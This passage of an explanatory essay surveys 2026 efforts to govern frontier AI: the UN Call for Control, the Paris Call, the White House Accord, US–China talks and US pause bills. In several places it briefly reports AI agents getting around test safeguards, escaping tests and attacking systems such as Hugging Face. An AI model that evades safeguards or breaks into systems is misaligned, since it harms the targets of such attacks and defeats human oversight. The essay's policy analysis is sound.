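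The US government already has considerable power over American developers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune found few rules behind these decisions and little transparency. The decisions restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the training of better ones. Still, a government that can make a company suspend a product for weeks could probably enforce a limit on training if it wanted to.

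### The call from 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The leaders make three requests:

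1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

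Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But UN members would only explore creating it, and the institution would call a meeting when an AI crossed a threshold. The leaders don't suggest any thresholds or say what such a meeting could order. They also ask companies for mandatory testing, although only governments can make it mandatory. They don't ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out.

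Leaders or foreign ministers signed for 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, making 22 names. Press reports give different totals, partly because some count names and others count countries. A day later, the Dutch government's version had 21 countries, so one more had apparently joined (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

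The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026). Neither did Russia, so no permanent member of the UN Security Council is a signatory. None of the five frontier developers is headquartered in a signatory country. The signatories still have some leverage, because the chip-machine maker ASML is based in the Netherlands and AI companies want to sell in Germany, Canada and Australia.

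Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to use that leverage. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. The 22 leaders did not threaten any of these measures.

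Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders have misunderstood the problem. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss site cash.ch, he said that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while Europe and America could enforce their existing laws now, including those against hacking. He is right that governments can act against careless companies without a treaty. But hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against an executive whose AI agents escaped from a test, and European fines wouldn't restrain a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe.

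UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the clearest request for a slower pace that week when he called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, though he has no power to impose it.

### Paris, seven weeks later

France signed a statement on 9 November, after President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, researchers and company leaders, many of them by video. The signatories of the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call, accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only France hadn't signed in September. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary,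 Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but their countries aren't among the six.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the September statement. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and better warnings about serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them.

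*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. That complaint seems fair, since *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Liability could eventually be the strongest part, because courts can order a company to pay damages, but so far governments have only promised to clarify the rules.

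### The White House Accord

The American government preferred a promise by American companies. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists the executives: Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

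1. Controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the others and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

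The first layer covers failures during tests, like the attack on Hugging Face. The second and third layers would also be useful if companies took them seriously. But the Accord is voluntary and creates no regulator, so a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that lies to consumers about its safety practices, but that power is much narrower. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understand that "they have to self-police".

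Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, as Enron chose Arthur Andersen. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Even if the steps became law, a company that passed every check could train more powerful models as fast as it liked.

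### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Only the American and Chinese governments can answer the fear that China will overtake America, and they started talking in May, when Trump visited China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which gives the Chinese government's account, says Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting reportedly planned for September as the first of its kind under Trump's administration.

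Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September, and Xi visited Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

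Even a vague channel could prevent a war. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick call could persuade it otherwise. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. The two governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than two months later, but took another nine years to limit their missiles. Setting up a hotline doesn't make a later agreement on limits likely.

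Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people must stay involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. If an officer launched an operation in which a drone chose its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second.

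VOA reports that the agreement wasn't in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no published text to show which version the leaders meant. According to Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

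In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Earlier, in November 2024, the White House published a narrower understanding between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

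Keeping a person involved may not achieve much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds has little control over the decisions. The Chinese and US armed forces both have reasons to want speed. Liao says China's army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries, and in September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

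Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He didn't say what these would be, but ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The table separates the kinds of commitment in these statements.

| | Talks | Incident warnings | Outside testing | Limit on use | Limit on development |
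|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | New institution suggested | Requested | Requested | None | None |
| US–China agreement, September | Agreed | Channel agreed, rules undefined | None | None | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Between companies | None | Promised, voluntary | None | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | New mechanism to be studied | Promised | Promised, no penalties | None | None |
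| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | "Joint guardrails", no details | None | None | Military, unwritten | None |

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to limit how capable AI may become, how much computing power a developer may use, or how fast AI may improve its successors. The wider statements contain no such limits either.

### Why the two governments don't want to slow down

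Trump says America opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his word for AI in general. He thinks the technology is "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomes dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These officials think an international authority would be worse than the dangers of AI, which they don't deny, or would make America lose its lead.

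Bessent says that any AI attack we see comes from Chinese models, and that America's best defence is for its own companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim is false, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The second is more reasonable, because better AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But that only requires American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones, not to advance as fast as possible. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

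The two-player race described earlier shows how a government could think this way without contradicting itself. With the numbers used there, officials who gave themselves an 80% chance of winning would turn down even an unbreakable agreement if they put the risk of catastrophe below 25%. To change their minds, someone would have to convince them that the danger is greater or their lead smaller than they think.

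China's official remarks are more welcoming but commit it to little. After the May summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" for everyone's benefit. Neither he nor Xi, in the remarks that Xinhua reported, proposed or ruled out slowing development. Guo mentioned development first, and China has an obvious reason to want more of it because it is behind.

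Chinese commentators are more suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expect further American restrictions, which they think will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. These views help explain why Beijing might see a limit proposed by Washington as one more restriction, though they aren't an official refusal to slow down.

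### The members of Congress who want to stop

Some American lawmakers want far more than their president does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, in addition to the ban and the pause. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Common Dreams quotes Sanders asking "the new Democratic majority" elected that month to enact both the pause and the ban, and to stop the building of data centres.

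They will probably have to wait, because bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, suggests that America stop training new frontier models now and negotiate an international halt that includes China.

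A narrower bill might have a better chance. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to keep people accountable for the military's use of AI. Neither has passed, but Congress could use them to put something like the Shenzhen understanding into American law.

### Is an agreement feasible?

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Less than a month before that deadline, the closest thing to a red line between the two leading AI powers was the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen.

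A stronger agreement may still be possible. Amodei may be right that an enforceable one would be very hard to get, but the two governments haven't tried and failed. Neither has publicly proposed a limit on development to the other. Their actions so far resemble parts of the first two stages in the plan by Scher and colleagues, but they haven't taken the harder steps in those stages, such as telling each other where their data centres are.

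They held the talks four months after agreeing to them, and reached an understanding about military decisions two months later. That is quick for diplomacy but slow compared with AI companies, which release new models every few months. Britain plans to make AI a main focus when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, though the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Nobody knows yet whether Trump would let foreign inspectors into American data centres, or whether Xi would accept a limit while America restricts China's access to chips. We would learn more from a modest offer than from further speeches. Either government could propose that each side give notice before a very large training run, which wouldn't require anyone to slow down or hand over a model. If the other side refused even that, Amodei's pessimism would seem much more justified.
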